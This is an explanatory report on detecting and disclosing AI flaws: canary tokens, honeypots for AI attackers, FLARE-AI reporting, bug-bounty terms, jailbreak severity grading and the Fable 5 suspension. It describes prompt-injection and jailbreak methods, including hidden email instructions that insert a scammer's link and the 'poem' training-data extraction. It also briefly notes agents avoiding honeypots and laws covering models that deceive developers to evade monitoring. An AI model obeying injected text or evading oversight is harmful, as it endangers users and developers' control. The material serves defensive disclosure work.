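A long random string almost never appears by chance. There are about 4.8 × 10²⁸ possible strings of 16 letters and digits, counting capitals separately, so even a million replies of 2,000 characters each have practically no chance of containing the right one. False alarms come instead from people and programs that handle the string for an innocent reason, such as a tester who pastes it into a bug report.

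Meaningful decoys are more likely than random strings to cause accidental matches. If a hospital plants a fake record under the name "John F. Kennedy", a filter for that name would also be triggered whenever somebody mentioned the president. The hospital can avoid this by filtering for the record's number instead, or by putting a random code in the record and searching for that.

Missed leaks are more common, because an exact-match search finds only the complete, unchanged string. Nayan and colleagues count a system prompt as leaked if someone reconstructs its meaning, even in different words. The matching rule also affects how much leakage a tester finds. When Nayan and colleagues used their detector against two automated attacks that learned from earlier attempts, the remaining leakage scored between 0.00 and 0.01 by exact matching, but between 0.01 and 0.09 when they counted partial matches.

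Testers can search for part of the token, but a part that is too short will match unrelated text. If the million replies consisted of random letters and digits, searching for any eight consecutive characters of the code would have less than a one in 10,000 chance of causing even one false alarm. Searching for any four would cause about 1,800. These figures are rough because real replies are mostly words, but they show that testers can shorten the match considerably before false alarms become a problem.

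A matching rule can't detect a leak that contains no part of the token. For example, the assistant might tell Ben that Ana has ordered pumps from Larkfield, but leave out the code. Testers can look for this by putting several invented facts in the email, such as a price and a delivery date, and checking the assistant's replies to Ben for any of them. A second model could read the replies faster, but it would also make mistakes. Serpa and colleagues advise against letting a model be the only judge of anything important.

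### Decoys for AI attackers

Defenders also use decoys to catch AI agents that attack computer systems. Thinkst, which sells a decoy service, reports that agents set it off in 100% of its internal tests, but doesn't say how many tests it ran. In Ghifiardi's tests, however, an agent ignored all the decoys in two sessions, one with fixed decoys and one with decoys that reacted to the attacker. It found a real key on the page for programmers and used it to copy the protected records.

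One explanation is that Thinkst's agents were exploring a network, while Ghifiardi's agent had already found what it needed. Ghifiardi therefore replaced the real key with a decoy. He ran 20 sessions with each of three set-ups, using a small model that knew which pages to try.

| Set-up | Sessions in which the agent copied the records | Sessions in which the defence cut it off |
|---|---|---|
| Real key on the page | 20 of 20 | 0 |
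| Page removed | 0 of 20 | 0 |
| Decoy key on the page | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Removing the real key stopped the theft with or without a decoy. The decoy helped by revealing the attacker, which removing the page could not do. Without the middle set-up, readers could easily have credited the decoy with preventing the theft. The study used one artificial target, so the results may not apply to stronger models or real networks.

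In *LLM Agent Honeypot* (2024), Reworr and Volkov looked for AI attackers on the open internet. For about three months their organisation, Palisade Research, ran decoy servers at ten internet addresses and invited attacks through SSH, a common way of logging in to a remote computer. The servers' messages and files contained prompt injections, such as an instruction to type the invented command "cat8193". An ordinary attack program wouldn't understand the instruction, and a person who followed it would need several seconds to read and answer it. The researchers' own test agents typically answered within 1.7 seconds, so an attacker who followed the instruction that quickly was probably an AI agent.

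The servers recorded 8,130,731 attempts, and Reworr and Volkov identified eight of them as potential AI agents. All eight had responded to a prompt injection, but one often took more than ten seconds between commands, and the researchers think it was probably a person.

A single program can make thousands of attempts, so eight in eight million attempts doesn't mean that one attacker in a million was an AI. The method misses any agent that ignores the injected instructions, and it could mistake a slow agent for a person. Some agents may never reach the test. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) cites work in which attacking agents skipped computers they suspected were honeypots.

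## Reporting a flaw to those who can fix it

Testers who get the email assistant to show a scammer's link need to report the flaw to someone who can fix it. Whom they tell, and how urgently, depends partly on whether the flaw has already harmed anyone.

### Flaws, vulnerabilities and incidents

A flaw is any reproducible behaviour of an AI system that causes or could cause harm. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) instead defines flaws as conditions or behaviours that allow a breach of a stated or implied policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects. This definition makes it clear that somebody has to decide what a system shouldn't do. Graphic violence is a flaw in a children's homework tutor but may be normal in a tool for crime novelists.

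A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could exploit, while an incident is an event that has caused harm. Longpre and colleagues designed a reporting form that sorts cases into four types of report, based on whether harm has already occurred and whether someone with bad intent could use the flaw.

| | Harm has occurred | No harm yet |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker could use the flaw | Security incident: a user clicks the scammer's link and loses data | Vulnerability: testers get the link into a summary |
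| No attacker could use it | Real-world incident: the summary drops the "not" from a doctor's email, and the patient takes the tablets | Hazard: testers notice the missing "not" |

Deleting the scammer's email would end one incident, but the flaw would remain until somebody changed the assistant.

### Three ways to handle a finding

If a tester publishes everything immediately, users can stop relying on the summaries that day and the company has a strong reason to fix the flaw quickly, but scammers learn the method at the same time.

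She can also report the flaw privately and never publish, perhaps because she has signed a non-disclosure agreement. Scammers learn nothing from her, but the company can put off the repair for years, its users can't protect themselves, and other companies with the same flaw never hear of it.

Coordinated disclosure combines a private report with later publication, on a date the reporter and vendor negotiate, sometimes through a third party. CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* distinguishes it from "responsible" disclosure, in which the reporter sets a deadline and expects the vendor to adapt. CERT/CC's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* avoids the word "responsible" because vendors call it irresponsible to publish before a fix exists, and finders say the same of slow fixes.

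The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has passed reports between finders and vendors since 1988. According to its *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017), most makers of ordinary software and most researchers follow a routine in which the vendor gets some time to fix a flaw before wider publication. This addresses each side's main complaint, since the vendor has time to work and the finder knows that the flaw will be made public. Research cited by Longpre and colleagues found that disclosure by outsiders greatly speeds up the release of fixes. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act now requires software manufacturers to have a process for coordinated disclosure.

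Researchers commonly give a vendor 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, did much to establish this limit after 2014, while CERT/CC usually allows 45 days. Neither limit suits every product. The operator of an online service can often fix a flaw for all its customers within days, but a flaw in a household device may require the owner to install new software or replace the device.

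### How researchers disclosed the leak of ChatGPT's training data

A case from 2023 shows coordinated disclosure of an AI flaw from beginning to end. On July 11, a researcher working on a different attack noticed that ChatGPT behaved strangely when a prompt told it to say "poem poem poem". His team later found that when asked to repeat the word forever, it eventually stopped and produced unrelated text. In one example in *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, this text included a real email address and phone number.

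The researchers didn't understand what they had found until July 31, when they compared ChatGPT's output with The Pile, a public collection of training text, and found long identical passages. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) describes the full study. The team gathered nine terabytes of public web text and counted a passage as memorised only if at least 50 consecutive tokens matched that text exactly. They recovered more than 10,000 training examples with about $200 of queries.

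The researchers who found the "poem" attack sent OpenAI a draft on August 30, discussed the attack with the company, and published on November 28, 90 days after the report and 140 days after the model's first odd reply. They also sent drafts to the developers of the other models in the study, although the attack worked on no other commercial model they tried.

The embargo kept only part of the finding secret. In early August, before OpenAI had the draft, several other people independently noticed the strange behaviour, and at least one posted about it. They didn't realise that the text came from the training data. An embargo depends on nobody else finding the flaw in the meantime, which is less likely when millions of people can trigger it by typing.

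After publication, 404 Media's *Google Researchers' Attack Convinces ChatGPT to Reveal Its Training Data* reported that ChatGPT refused the request. But in The Decoder's *Research team exploits ChatGPT vulnerability to extract training data*, a reporter's one informal test of a version of the same model, through Microsoft's cloud service, suggested that it was still affected. If that was right, the fix covered ChatGPT but not Microsoft's service, and Microsoft also needed the report.

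The researchers distinguish the exploit, the "poem" prompt, from the underlying vulnerability, which is that the model has memorised training data and can be pushed out of its normal behaviour. OpenAI could block the exploit by rejecting requests to repeat a word many times, but another prompt might still extract the same memorised text.

### What changes when the flaw is in an AI model

CERT/CC's disclosure process works best when one vendor can reproduce a flaw, fix it and send the fix to everyone. AI flaws often don't meet one of these conditions. The table shows how this affects the report, its recipients and the embargo.

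| Difference | Report | Recipients | Embargo |
|---|---|---|---|
| The failure occurs only some of the time | Gives the numbers of attempts and failures, the model version and the settings | Need access to the same version to repeat the test | Ends early only if a retest with enough attempts succeeds |
| One attack works on several developers' models | Lists every model tested, including those that resisted | Every affected developer, perhaps through a coordinator | Has one date for everyone, because the first publication exposes them all |
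| Retraining may not remove the flaw | Describes the weakness and several variants of the attack | Include companies that build products on the model, since they can limit the damage | Ends on a fixed date, because a full repair may never come |
| Nobody can recall released weights | Names the exact release and any known models made from it | Include websites that host the weights and companies that run copies | Gives people time to add safeguards but can't make old copies safe |

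If a hidden instruction works in 30% of attempts, a developer who tries it five times has a 17% chance of seeing it fail every time, and may close the report. If 40 attempts after the repair all fail, the tester can be 95% confident only that the success rate is below about 7%, which could still mean thousands of successful attacks on a popular product. The tester and the developer should therefore agree in advance how low the rate has to be and how many attempts to make. The tester should also save dated results, because the company behind an online service can change the model without telling anyone.

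When an attack works on many models, it may be hard to find everyone who needs the report. CERT/CC once handled a weakness that affected every classifier (a program that sorts data into categories) trained by gradient descent, a very common training method. The method's inventors didn't run the affected products, and CERT/CC had no easy way to identify the products that used it. A jailbreak that works on three leading chatbots is easier to report because the three developers are well known, but there may be thousands of companies that have built products on their models. Telling more of these companies protects more users but makes a leak more likely.

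The ChatGPT case shows why further training may not be enough. Training the model to be a polite assistant had hidden the memorised text without deleting it. ChatGPT seemed to have memorised almost nothing when given ordinary prompts, but the "poem" prompt made it emit training data about 150 times as often. A company that uses such a model can sometimes limit the harm without waiting for a better one, as the maker of the email assistant could by removing all links from summaries.

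Released weights are hard to repair, like the household devices CERT/CC describes, but with weights the developer usually has no way to reach the copies. She can publish a corrected model, but anyone who kept the old one can go on using it, so a working attack may remain useful long after the embargo ends. Companies that run the old model would not learn of the danger if the flaw were never disclosed, so they need to know at least which release is affected and how to protect themselves.

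### The 2025 proposal for coordinated flaw reporting

Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee argued in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* that AI needs its own version of the disclosure process used in software security. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre, Appel and 32 others, later developed such a system in more detail, with three main parts.

The first is a standard flaw report. It identifies the system, gives the time of the test, describes the flaw and how to reproduce it, lists the policies the flaw violates, and includes tags that help the recipient decide what to fix first. If the flaw is in the model's output, the report should also state how often relevant prompts produce the bad output.

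Developers would then run disclosure programmes that accept more than security flaws. Many developers offer only an email address, which makes it hard for someone reporting a flaw to stay anonymous while answering the company's questions. Longpre and Appel want an interface that allows both, along with published rules for testers, a safe harbour, and rewards for useful reports. They ask companies that reward only security reports to include safety and trustworthiness.

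The last part is a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would send each report to everyone who can act on it, including data suppliers, model developers, model-hosting websites, app makers and government agencies. For sensitive flaws, it would set an embargo and handle requests to extend it. The public would learn of these flaws after the embargo ended.

A centre of this kind would spare researchers from working out which of several hundred companies use a model. But its descriptions of many unrepaired flaws would make it a valuable target for attackers. Competing companies would also have to trust it with their weaknesses.

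### How FLARE-AI writes and sends a report

FLARE-AI (Flaw Reporting for AI) puts the standard report and the shared distribution into practice. Its designers first compared 12 existing reporting systems, run by AI developers, security agencies and incident databases. Only three accepted anonymous reports. The number of fields ranged from seven on one of OpenAI's forms to 53 on MITRE's. Most systems asked for the model's name but had no standard field for its version or for how the reporter had used it, both of which a developer needs to repair a flaw.

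The designers also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. People who write reports wanted a short form, while those who receive them wanted more information. The resulting form has up to 30 fields, six of them required, and shows only the questions that fit the case. If a report involves sexual images of children, the form stops and directs the reporter to the proper authorities, because even sending the evidence may be a crime.

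When the reporter has finished, FLARE-AI produces a file that other organisations' software can read. She can download it and send it herself, or choose recipients from a list of developers, agencies and databases. Based on her answers, FLARE-AI adds the developer of any model she names, and proposes CERT/CC for a security vulnerability and incident databases when harm has occurred.

FLARE-AI doesn't fill the role of the proposed centre. It can pass on a request for an embargo, but nobody at FLARE-AI settles a dispute about one. By default it also stores no reports, which makes it a less attractive target. (The paper describes ways for recipients to retrieve and search reports, which would require somebody to store them, but doesn't explain who.)

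There is still little evidence that FLARE-AI works. Security researchers used early versions to report real flaws they had already found, and their complaints led to changes such as an "unknown" option for people who can't identify the model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google helped with the design, and several organisations have committed to receiving reports. These commitments are evidence of interest more than of success, because Longpre and colleagues leave open whether FLARE-AI increases the number of reports or speeds up repairs.

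### A sample report for the email assistant

The following report uses fields similar to FLARE-AI's. Its product and results are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Inbox assistant 2.3, web version, default settings, tested February 23–25, 2026 |
| Type | Vulnerability: an attacker could use it, and the testers know of no harm so far |
| Description | Hidden text in an incoming email makes the assistant put the sender's link in its summary |
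| Expected behaviour | The assistant summarises the email without obeying it |
| Steps to reproduce | Send the attached email to a test account that holds ten ordinary emails, ask for a summary of the inbox, and search the summary for the code in the link |
| Frequency | 12 of 40 attempts (30%, with a 95% confidence interval of 17% to 47%); 0 of 40 when the email contained the link but no instruction |
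| Other systems | 5 of 40 attempts on an assistant that uses another developer's model |
| Possible harm | A user trusts the link and enters a password or installs malware |
| Evidence | The test emails and all 120 summaries |
| Possible remedy | Remove links from summaries |
| Already public | No |
| Recipients | The makers of both assistants, the developers of both models, and CERT/CC |
| Disclosure plan | Reported March 2, 2026; publication May 31, 2026, unless the parties agree on another date |

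The link leads to a harmless page that the testers control, and its random code serves as a canary token. The 40 attempts without the instruction test whether the assistant copies links into its summaries anyway. It never did, so the hidden text is the likely cause.

The testers send their report to the model developers because both assistants failed, which suggests that the weakness lies partly in the models. The makers of the assistants need the report too, because only they can remove the links. Knowing whether the flaw has already been published helps a recipient decide how quickly to act, but of the 12 systems in the FLARE-AI survey, only CERT/CC's and Google's forms include that question.

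### Which flaws AI companies agree to receive

A good report is useless if the company has no way to receive it. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors. They took the companies from product lists in nine categories compiled by Gartner, a market research firm, and looked for policies on each company's website, on the main platforms for reporting flaws, and in web search results.

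They found no reporting channel at 96 of the companies, or 36%. Another 40% paid for valid reports, 16% accepted reports without paying, and the remaining 8% gave little more than a contact address. Model developers did better than the rest, with only 8% having no channel.

Only 48 vendors (18%) mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Piao and colleagues divided the relevant text into 422 passages and labelled each by its content. Two of the researchers independently labelled 100 random passages. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.816, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. One researcher then labelled the rest.

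The table shows how often the policies accepted or excluded six kinds of flaw.

| Kind of flaw | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Copying a model by querying it | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| False statements by the model | 1 | 6 |

The numbers are small, but vendors clearly prefer reports of flaws that resemble ordinary security failures. The sample report about the scammer's link would have a fair chance of being accepted, but one about the missing "not" in the doctor's email probably wouldn't, even though that omission could lead to physical injury.

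Eight vendors excluded flaws without a clear effect on security, and seven excluded behaviour they considered normal for a model. Five excluded flaws that a tester couldn't reproduce reliably, which might rule out an attack that succeeds 30% of the time. Google said it excluded jailbreaks because they affect only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent completely. The first reason is sound if a user tricks a chatbot into swearing at him, but weaker if the chatbot explains how to harm somebody else.

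A company may still accept reports of flaws that its reward programme excludes. Eight vendors, including OpenAI, directed people reporting AI flaws to a separate form or address but offered no reward. A policy that never mentions AI may also cover AI flaws. Cursor, which makes a programming assistant, had such a policy but fixed a prompt injection flaw that let attackers run code on a user's computer. However, researchers can't know before reporting whether such a policy covers their finding, and may not bother to report it.

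Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with public records of AI incidents. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents, but only about 5% of the vendors accepted reports about such content. News coverage probably exaggerates this gap, because journalists notice an offensive chatbot more easily than a stolen database. More than 15 companies updated their policies in the first eight months of 2025, so the counts may already be out of date.

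### What developers must report by law

Most legal reporting duties begin only after someone is harmed. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, to report serious incidents to national authorities. An incident is serious if it leads to death or serious damage to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious damage to property or the environment. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. A red-team finding that harmed nobody doesn't meet the Article 73 definition.

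California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires developers of the largest models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state, normally within 15 days. Three of the four kinds involve actual harm, such as an injury after a developer loses control of a model. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, even if no one is hurt. The law excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it, so a developer doesn't have to report a red team's success in such a test. If the same model did this during ordinary work inside the company, the developer might have to report it.

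New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, creates a similar duty with a limit of 72 hours.

None of these rules would cover the scammer's link while it remained a test result. If a flaw causes a reportable incident, the developer must file a separate report with the authority, because FLARE-AI doesn't prepare submissions for regulators.

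## What to publish, and who grades the severity

Once testers have set a disclosure date, they still have to decide how much of the finding to publish. The testers who got a scammer's link into the email assistant's summary could announce the flaw on May 31 without publishing the email that triggers it. Most findings have five parts that testers can release at different times.

| Part | For the email assistant | What an attacker gains |
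|---|---|---|
| Existence | An incoming email can change the summary | He knows that it is worth looking for the flaw |
| Severity | The attack worked in 30% of attempts, and a user could lose a password | He can compare it with other flaws |
| General method | The sender hides instructions in the email | He knows where to start but still has to find wording that works |
| Exact prompt | The test email | He has a working attack to copy |
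| Harmful output | The summary with the link | Nothing, because the link leads to the testers' own page |

The last row would be very different for a jailbreak that made a chatbot explain how to produce a nerve agent. The output would be the most dangerous part. A prompt loses its value to attackers once it stops working, but correct instructions for a weapon stay dangerous after the repair, so testers should never publish them.

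### The case for withholding details

People who want to keep details secret until a flaw is fixed usually assume that the details help attackers, that the flaw can be fixed, and that the details will be published once it is.

Publishing an exact prompt helps attackers more than publishing a general method. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes "Do Anything Now", a jailbreak from ChatGPT's early days. Users could add the same text to almost any forbidden question and get an answer, so an attacker needed no skill. In February 2026, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published a general method called Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which improves an attack using only the model's responses. The paper gives readers no ready-made prompt, but it may save a capable attacker months of work.

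Whether a flaw can be repaired is less certain. Developers can often block a particular prompt, but CNAS considers all models vulnerable in principle. A model learns from examples which requests to refuse, and no set of examples perfectly separates those from the requests it should answer. In April 2026, AISI found a universal jailbreak, one that works across a wide range of harmful requests, in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours.

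The terms a tester agrees to determine whether she can publish her findings once the flaw is fixed. If they bar her from ever publishing, secrecy continues to protect the developer's reputation even after it no longer protects anyone from the attack.

### The case for publishing

The flaw also affects other people, such as companies that have built products on the model. This is a good reason to tell those companies, but it doesn't require publishing, because a private message would reach them without informing attackers.

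Publication also puts pressure on developers, but most of that pressure probably comes from a deadline they can't postpone indefinitely. A tester can set a deadline without threatening to release the exact prompt.

The strongest argument for publishing findings is that customers and governments need to know when testers have disproved a safety claim, such as a company's claim that its chatbot won't help anyone build a weapon. They need to know that the flaw exists, how severe it is and preferably how often the attack worked, but they don't need the prompt. However, people who can't see the prompt have to trust whoever graded the severity.

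### When several developers are affected or nobody can fix the flaw

Suppose a jailbreak works on models from three developers. One fixes it in two weeks, another takes ten weeks and the third never replies. If the tester publishes the prompt after two weeks, she exposes the customers of the other two. If she waits for all three to fix it, the developer that never replied can delay publication indefinitely.

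She can tell all three developers on the same day and set one date, perhaps 90 days later, for publishing the flaw's existence, severity and general method. She should withhold the exact prompt while it still works on any of the models. On that date she should also name the developer that never replied. Naming it may attract attackers to its model, but its customers can't protect themselves from a flaw they don't know about.

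If nobody can fix the jailbreak, waiting for a repair before publishing means never publishing, so what to publish should depend on what readers could do with the information. For example, if the makers of other email assistants knew the general method behind the scammer's link, they could remove links from their summaries. Ordinary users can do almost nothing about a jailbreak that gets a model to give weapons instructions, so it makes more sense to publish only that flaw's existence and severity and to give the method privately to developers and governments.

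### What the biology bounties allow testers to publish

In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue that the present system prevents this kind of partial publication. They say that many developers have no proper channel for jailbreak reports, that existing bounties require broad non-disclosure agreements, and that developers grade severity themselves by criteria they don't publish.

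Better-paid bounties and a greater role for outside experts would benefit people like Barton-Cooper, who looks for jailbreaks, and Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers and governments. Barton-Cooper says he emailed SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon. He says he received only an automated reply.

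Their complaint about NDAs fits the terms of Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), which pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that gets detailed answers to a set of harmful biology questions. Participants may say that the programme exists and that they belong to it, but they may not disclose any jailbreak without Anthropic's consent, even after the company has fixed it. This seems to rule out warning another developer. Anthropic, however, may publish the data that participants submit. The complaint about grading is also fair, because Anthropic decides the reward by an internal rubric.

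OpenAI's terms are less clear. In April 2026 OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for one prompt that got answers to all five of its biology questions without triggering moderation. Its NDA covered "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications", which Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote. In July OpenAI (2026) turned the bounty into a permanent private programme and raised the reward to $50,000. The new programme still requires an NDA, but OpenAI's announcement doesn't describe what the NDA covers.

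Researchers outside the bounties have at least one place to report a biology jailbreak. Anthropic's May 2026 policy excluded jailbreaks from its general bug bounty, but gave an email address for them and asked for enough detail to reproduce the problem. In that policy, Anthropic supports publication once it and the researcher have agreed on the timing, but the policy was mainly for ordinary security flaws and doesn't make clear whether the same terms apply to emailed jailbreaks. Email is also a weak channel if nobody has to reply, as Barton-Cooper's experience with SpaceXAI suggests.

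Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep NDAs for full prompts and harmful outputs, but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. Researchers could also notify governments and other affected developers. This seems better than the present rules because it withholds the details attackers could use but still lets the public learn that a safeguard failed.

### Why Google excludes jailbreaks

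Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* gives three reasons for leaving jailbreaks out of its reward programme: they usually affect only the user's own session, they may be impossible to eliminate, and it is hard to tell whether two of them are the same. Google pays only the first person to report a bug, so it needs a rule for recognising duplicates.

This is a difficulty for a programme that pays for each report, but it doesn't explain why Google can't accept jailbreak reports without paying for them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the feedback buttons in Google's product. They could mark a response as unsafe, but they couldn't describe the method behind it and received no acknowledgement. They also dispute Google's claim that repairs require long-term work, since some defences can use a few examples to block a whole class of jailbreaks.

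For the flaws it does accept, Google has a more open publication policy than the biology bounties. It asks for reasonable notice and time to make a repair, but doesn't try to control what researchers disclose afterwards. In its first year, the programme received more than 140 reports on generative AI, and about one in six led to a product change.

### How a jailbreak report took Claude Fable 5 offline

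In June 2026, a dispute over severity led to the withdrawal of a widely used model. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 has stronger safeguards for general use. Only selected partners could use Mythos 5 for defensive security work.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) confirms that Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. After the US government learned of their report, it imposed export controls on June 12 that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and a second model, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the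 next day.

Much of the rest comes from unnamed sources or from one side. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports most of these claims.

| Claim | Who makes it | What else is known |
|---|---|---|
| The jailbreak was a threat to national security | Unnamed sources who spoke to Axios | Anthropic says that it exposed no capability unique to Mythos 5 |
| Several other companies had also jailbroken the model | CNAS | Axios reports that at least five other companies called officials, but not that they had jailbroken it |
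| The government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to act and no details of the threat | An unnamed source at Anthropic | An official says that the two sides had already talked for hours that day |
| Anthropic didn't take the problem seriously | An unnamed source familiar with the government's thinking | Anthropic told officials that the jailbreak was simple and possible on other models |
| The researchers asked only what normal defenders would ask | Katie Moussouris, who runs the company Luta Security | She had read the report, which Anthropic gave her |

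Anthropic's tests are the most detailed public evidence that the jailbreak was minor. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models that Anthropic names, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. However, Anthropic had an obvious interest in the result, and its tests covered the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, so they don't rule out that the technique could have uncovered harder ones.

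Outsiders therefore knew a jailbreak existed and heard conflicting accounts of its severity, but couldn't check them without the report. A severity grade from an expert both sides trusted might have helped, even if the prompts had stayed secret.

Anthropic says a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and responses, blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. But it also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before.

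### Anthropic's cyber jailbreak programme

When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting flaws, where researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks of the model. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, anyone can submit one without signing an NDA. Researchers can publish after coordinating the timing with Anthropic and can report the same jailbreak to other developers, but they are not paid. These terms are much closer to coordinated disclosure than those of Anthropic's biology bounty, under which researchers might have to keep a jailbreak secret for good.

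Anthropic divides the requests that its cyber classifiers assess into four groups:

- *Prohibited uses*, such as writing ransomware, help attackers far more than defenders.
- *High-risk dual uses*, such as developing exploits, are part of legitimate security work but could cause serious harm. Anthropic blocks them until it has better ways of recognising trusted users.
- *Low-risk dual uses* include finding vulnerabilities that other models can already find. Anthropic blocks many of these as a safety margin.
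- *Benign uses*, such as fixing known vulnerabilities, should normally go through.

These classifiers don't cover attempts to reveal the system prompt or scams that involve no malware. Anthropic places the Amazon technique in the safety margin.

### Grading a jailbreak

Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) framework, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Assessors score each jailbreak on four criteria.

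| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do nearly as much | The output greatly speeds up the work of experts |
| Breadth | The technique works on only one vulnerability | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | An attacker needs skilled prompting and many attempts | It works on the first or second try |
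| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter has kept it secret | It is already public |

The total gives a level from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0 whatever its other scores. Assessors can raise the calculated level but not lower it. They might raise it if no fix is likely soon, or if a narrow jailbreak reveals a critical new vulnerability in widely used software.

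Suppose a tester finds a way of phrasing requests that makes Fable 5 search for one type of vulnerability that it should refuse to look for. The model finds only slightly more than free tools do, so the capability gain is low but not zero. Breadth is fairly low, because the technique works on many programs but covers only one type of vulnerability. Ease of weaponisation is low, since a skilled user needs about 20 attempts for each success. The tester has told only Anthropic, so discoverability is zero. The result would probably be CJS-1.

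If the tester posted the exact prompt online, discoverability would rise to its maximum, and the jailbreak might move up a level even though the model hadn't changed. If free tools later matched the model's capabilities, the level would fall to CJS-0. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a vulnerability that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find it before then would have been severe, but every scanner can detect it now. A published grade should therefore include its date and a note on whether the technique was public at the time.

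The CJS framework doesn't count how many developers a jailbreak affects. This could cause a problem if assessors compare a model with rivals they have also jailbroken. A technique that worked on every leading model might then give little capability gain on any one of them, since an attacker could get the same help elsewhere. By contrast, 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from a bounty programme for AI flaws, gives up to 4 of 10 points for the share of developers and models affected. CNAS proposes another criterion missing from the CJS framework, which is whether the jailbreak works only in a single exchange or also while an agent carries out a long task.

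Publishing the criteria helps outside experts challenge a grade, but Anthropic still reviews the reports about its own model. The rule against lowering a level offers limited protection, because a developer that wanted a low grade could give low scores on the four criteria.

### An independent clearing house

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent organisation to do the grading. Their clearing house would accept reports all year, check submitters' identities, and grade each jailbreak with help from outside specialists. Like the Disclosure Coordination Center that Longpre, Appel and others proposed in 2025, it would notify affected developers and government bodies under an embargo. Afterwards it would help researchers publish, pay them a bounty, and release statistics on how many jailbreaks each model had and how long fixes took.

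Participating developers would fund the bounties. Barton-Cooper and Gleave don't specify who would pay for the staff and specialists, which could determine how independent the grading is. If developers paid for each severe finding, they would have a reason to prefer a lenient grader. An annual fee based on a developer's size would weaken that incentive, though a large company could still threaten to leave. Public money would avoid this problem but might make foreign developers less willing to take part.

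The clearing house's staff, outside specialists, affected developers and some officials would see jailbreaks before they are fixed. After the Fable 5 suspension, developers have reason to worry that officials will take a product offline before anyone has agreed on how severe the jailbreak is. The clearing house could reduce this risk by sending its own severity grade with the first notice, but it would have to grade quickly.

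CNAS would give much of this work to the government instead. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models, and the National Security Agency would reproduce each reported jailbreak, try it on other models, grade its severity and authorise publication. They may have better access to classified information about threats than a private body. But the National Security Agency also gathers intelligence, so researchers might suspect it of keeping useful jailbreaks for itself.

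Any such body would also be a target for attackers. FLARE-AI avoids this by storing no reports, but this body would need the prompts to check whether a repair works. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also propose that it host shared datasets that developers could use to train their filters. These would probably contain thousands of exact prompts, the part of a finding that attackers can use most easily. A safer clearing house would delete harmful outputs after grading them, store prompts separately from the rest of each report, and delete its copies once the affected developers had passed a retest. It would still accumulate prompts for jailbreaks that nobody can fix.

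Developers already have a narrower way to share findings. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has arranged an information-sharing agreement among members including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Sharing findings this way can warn several large developers without creating a new organisation, and the members presumably bear the cost. But developers outside the Forum may not get the warning, and the public gets no independent severity grade. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask the Forum to publish how much its members use the agreement, which would show whether they regularly share jailbreaks or have only agreed to allow it.

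## Rules of conduct and legal protection for testers

A developer may welcome a report and still object to how the tester found the flaw. Whether the tester risks a lawsuit or a closed account depends on how she ran the test and what the developer has promised. Most such promises cover only "good faith" research.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) quotes the US Department of Justice's 2022 definition of good-faith security research. Under this definition, researchers must access a computer solely for good-faith testing, investigation or correction of a security flaw, work in a way designed to avoid harm, and use what they learn mainly to promote security or safety. The definition is circular because it relies on the term "good-faith", so testers also need more specific rules.

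### What good faith requires in practice

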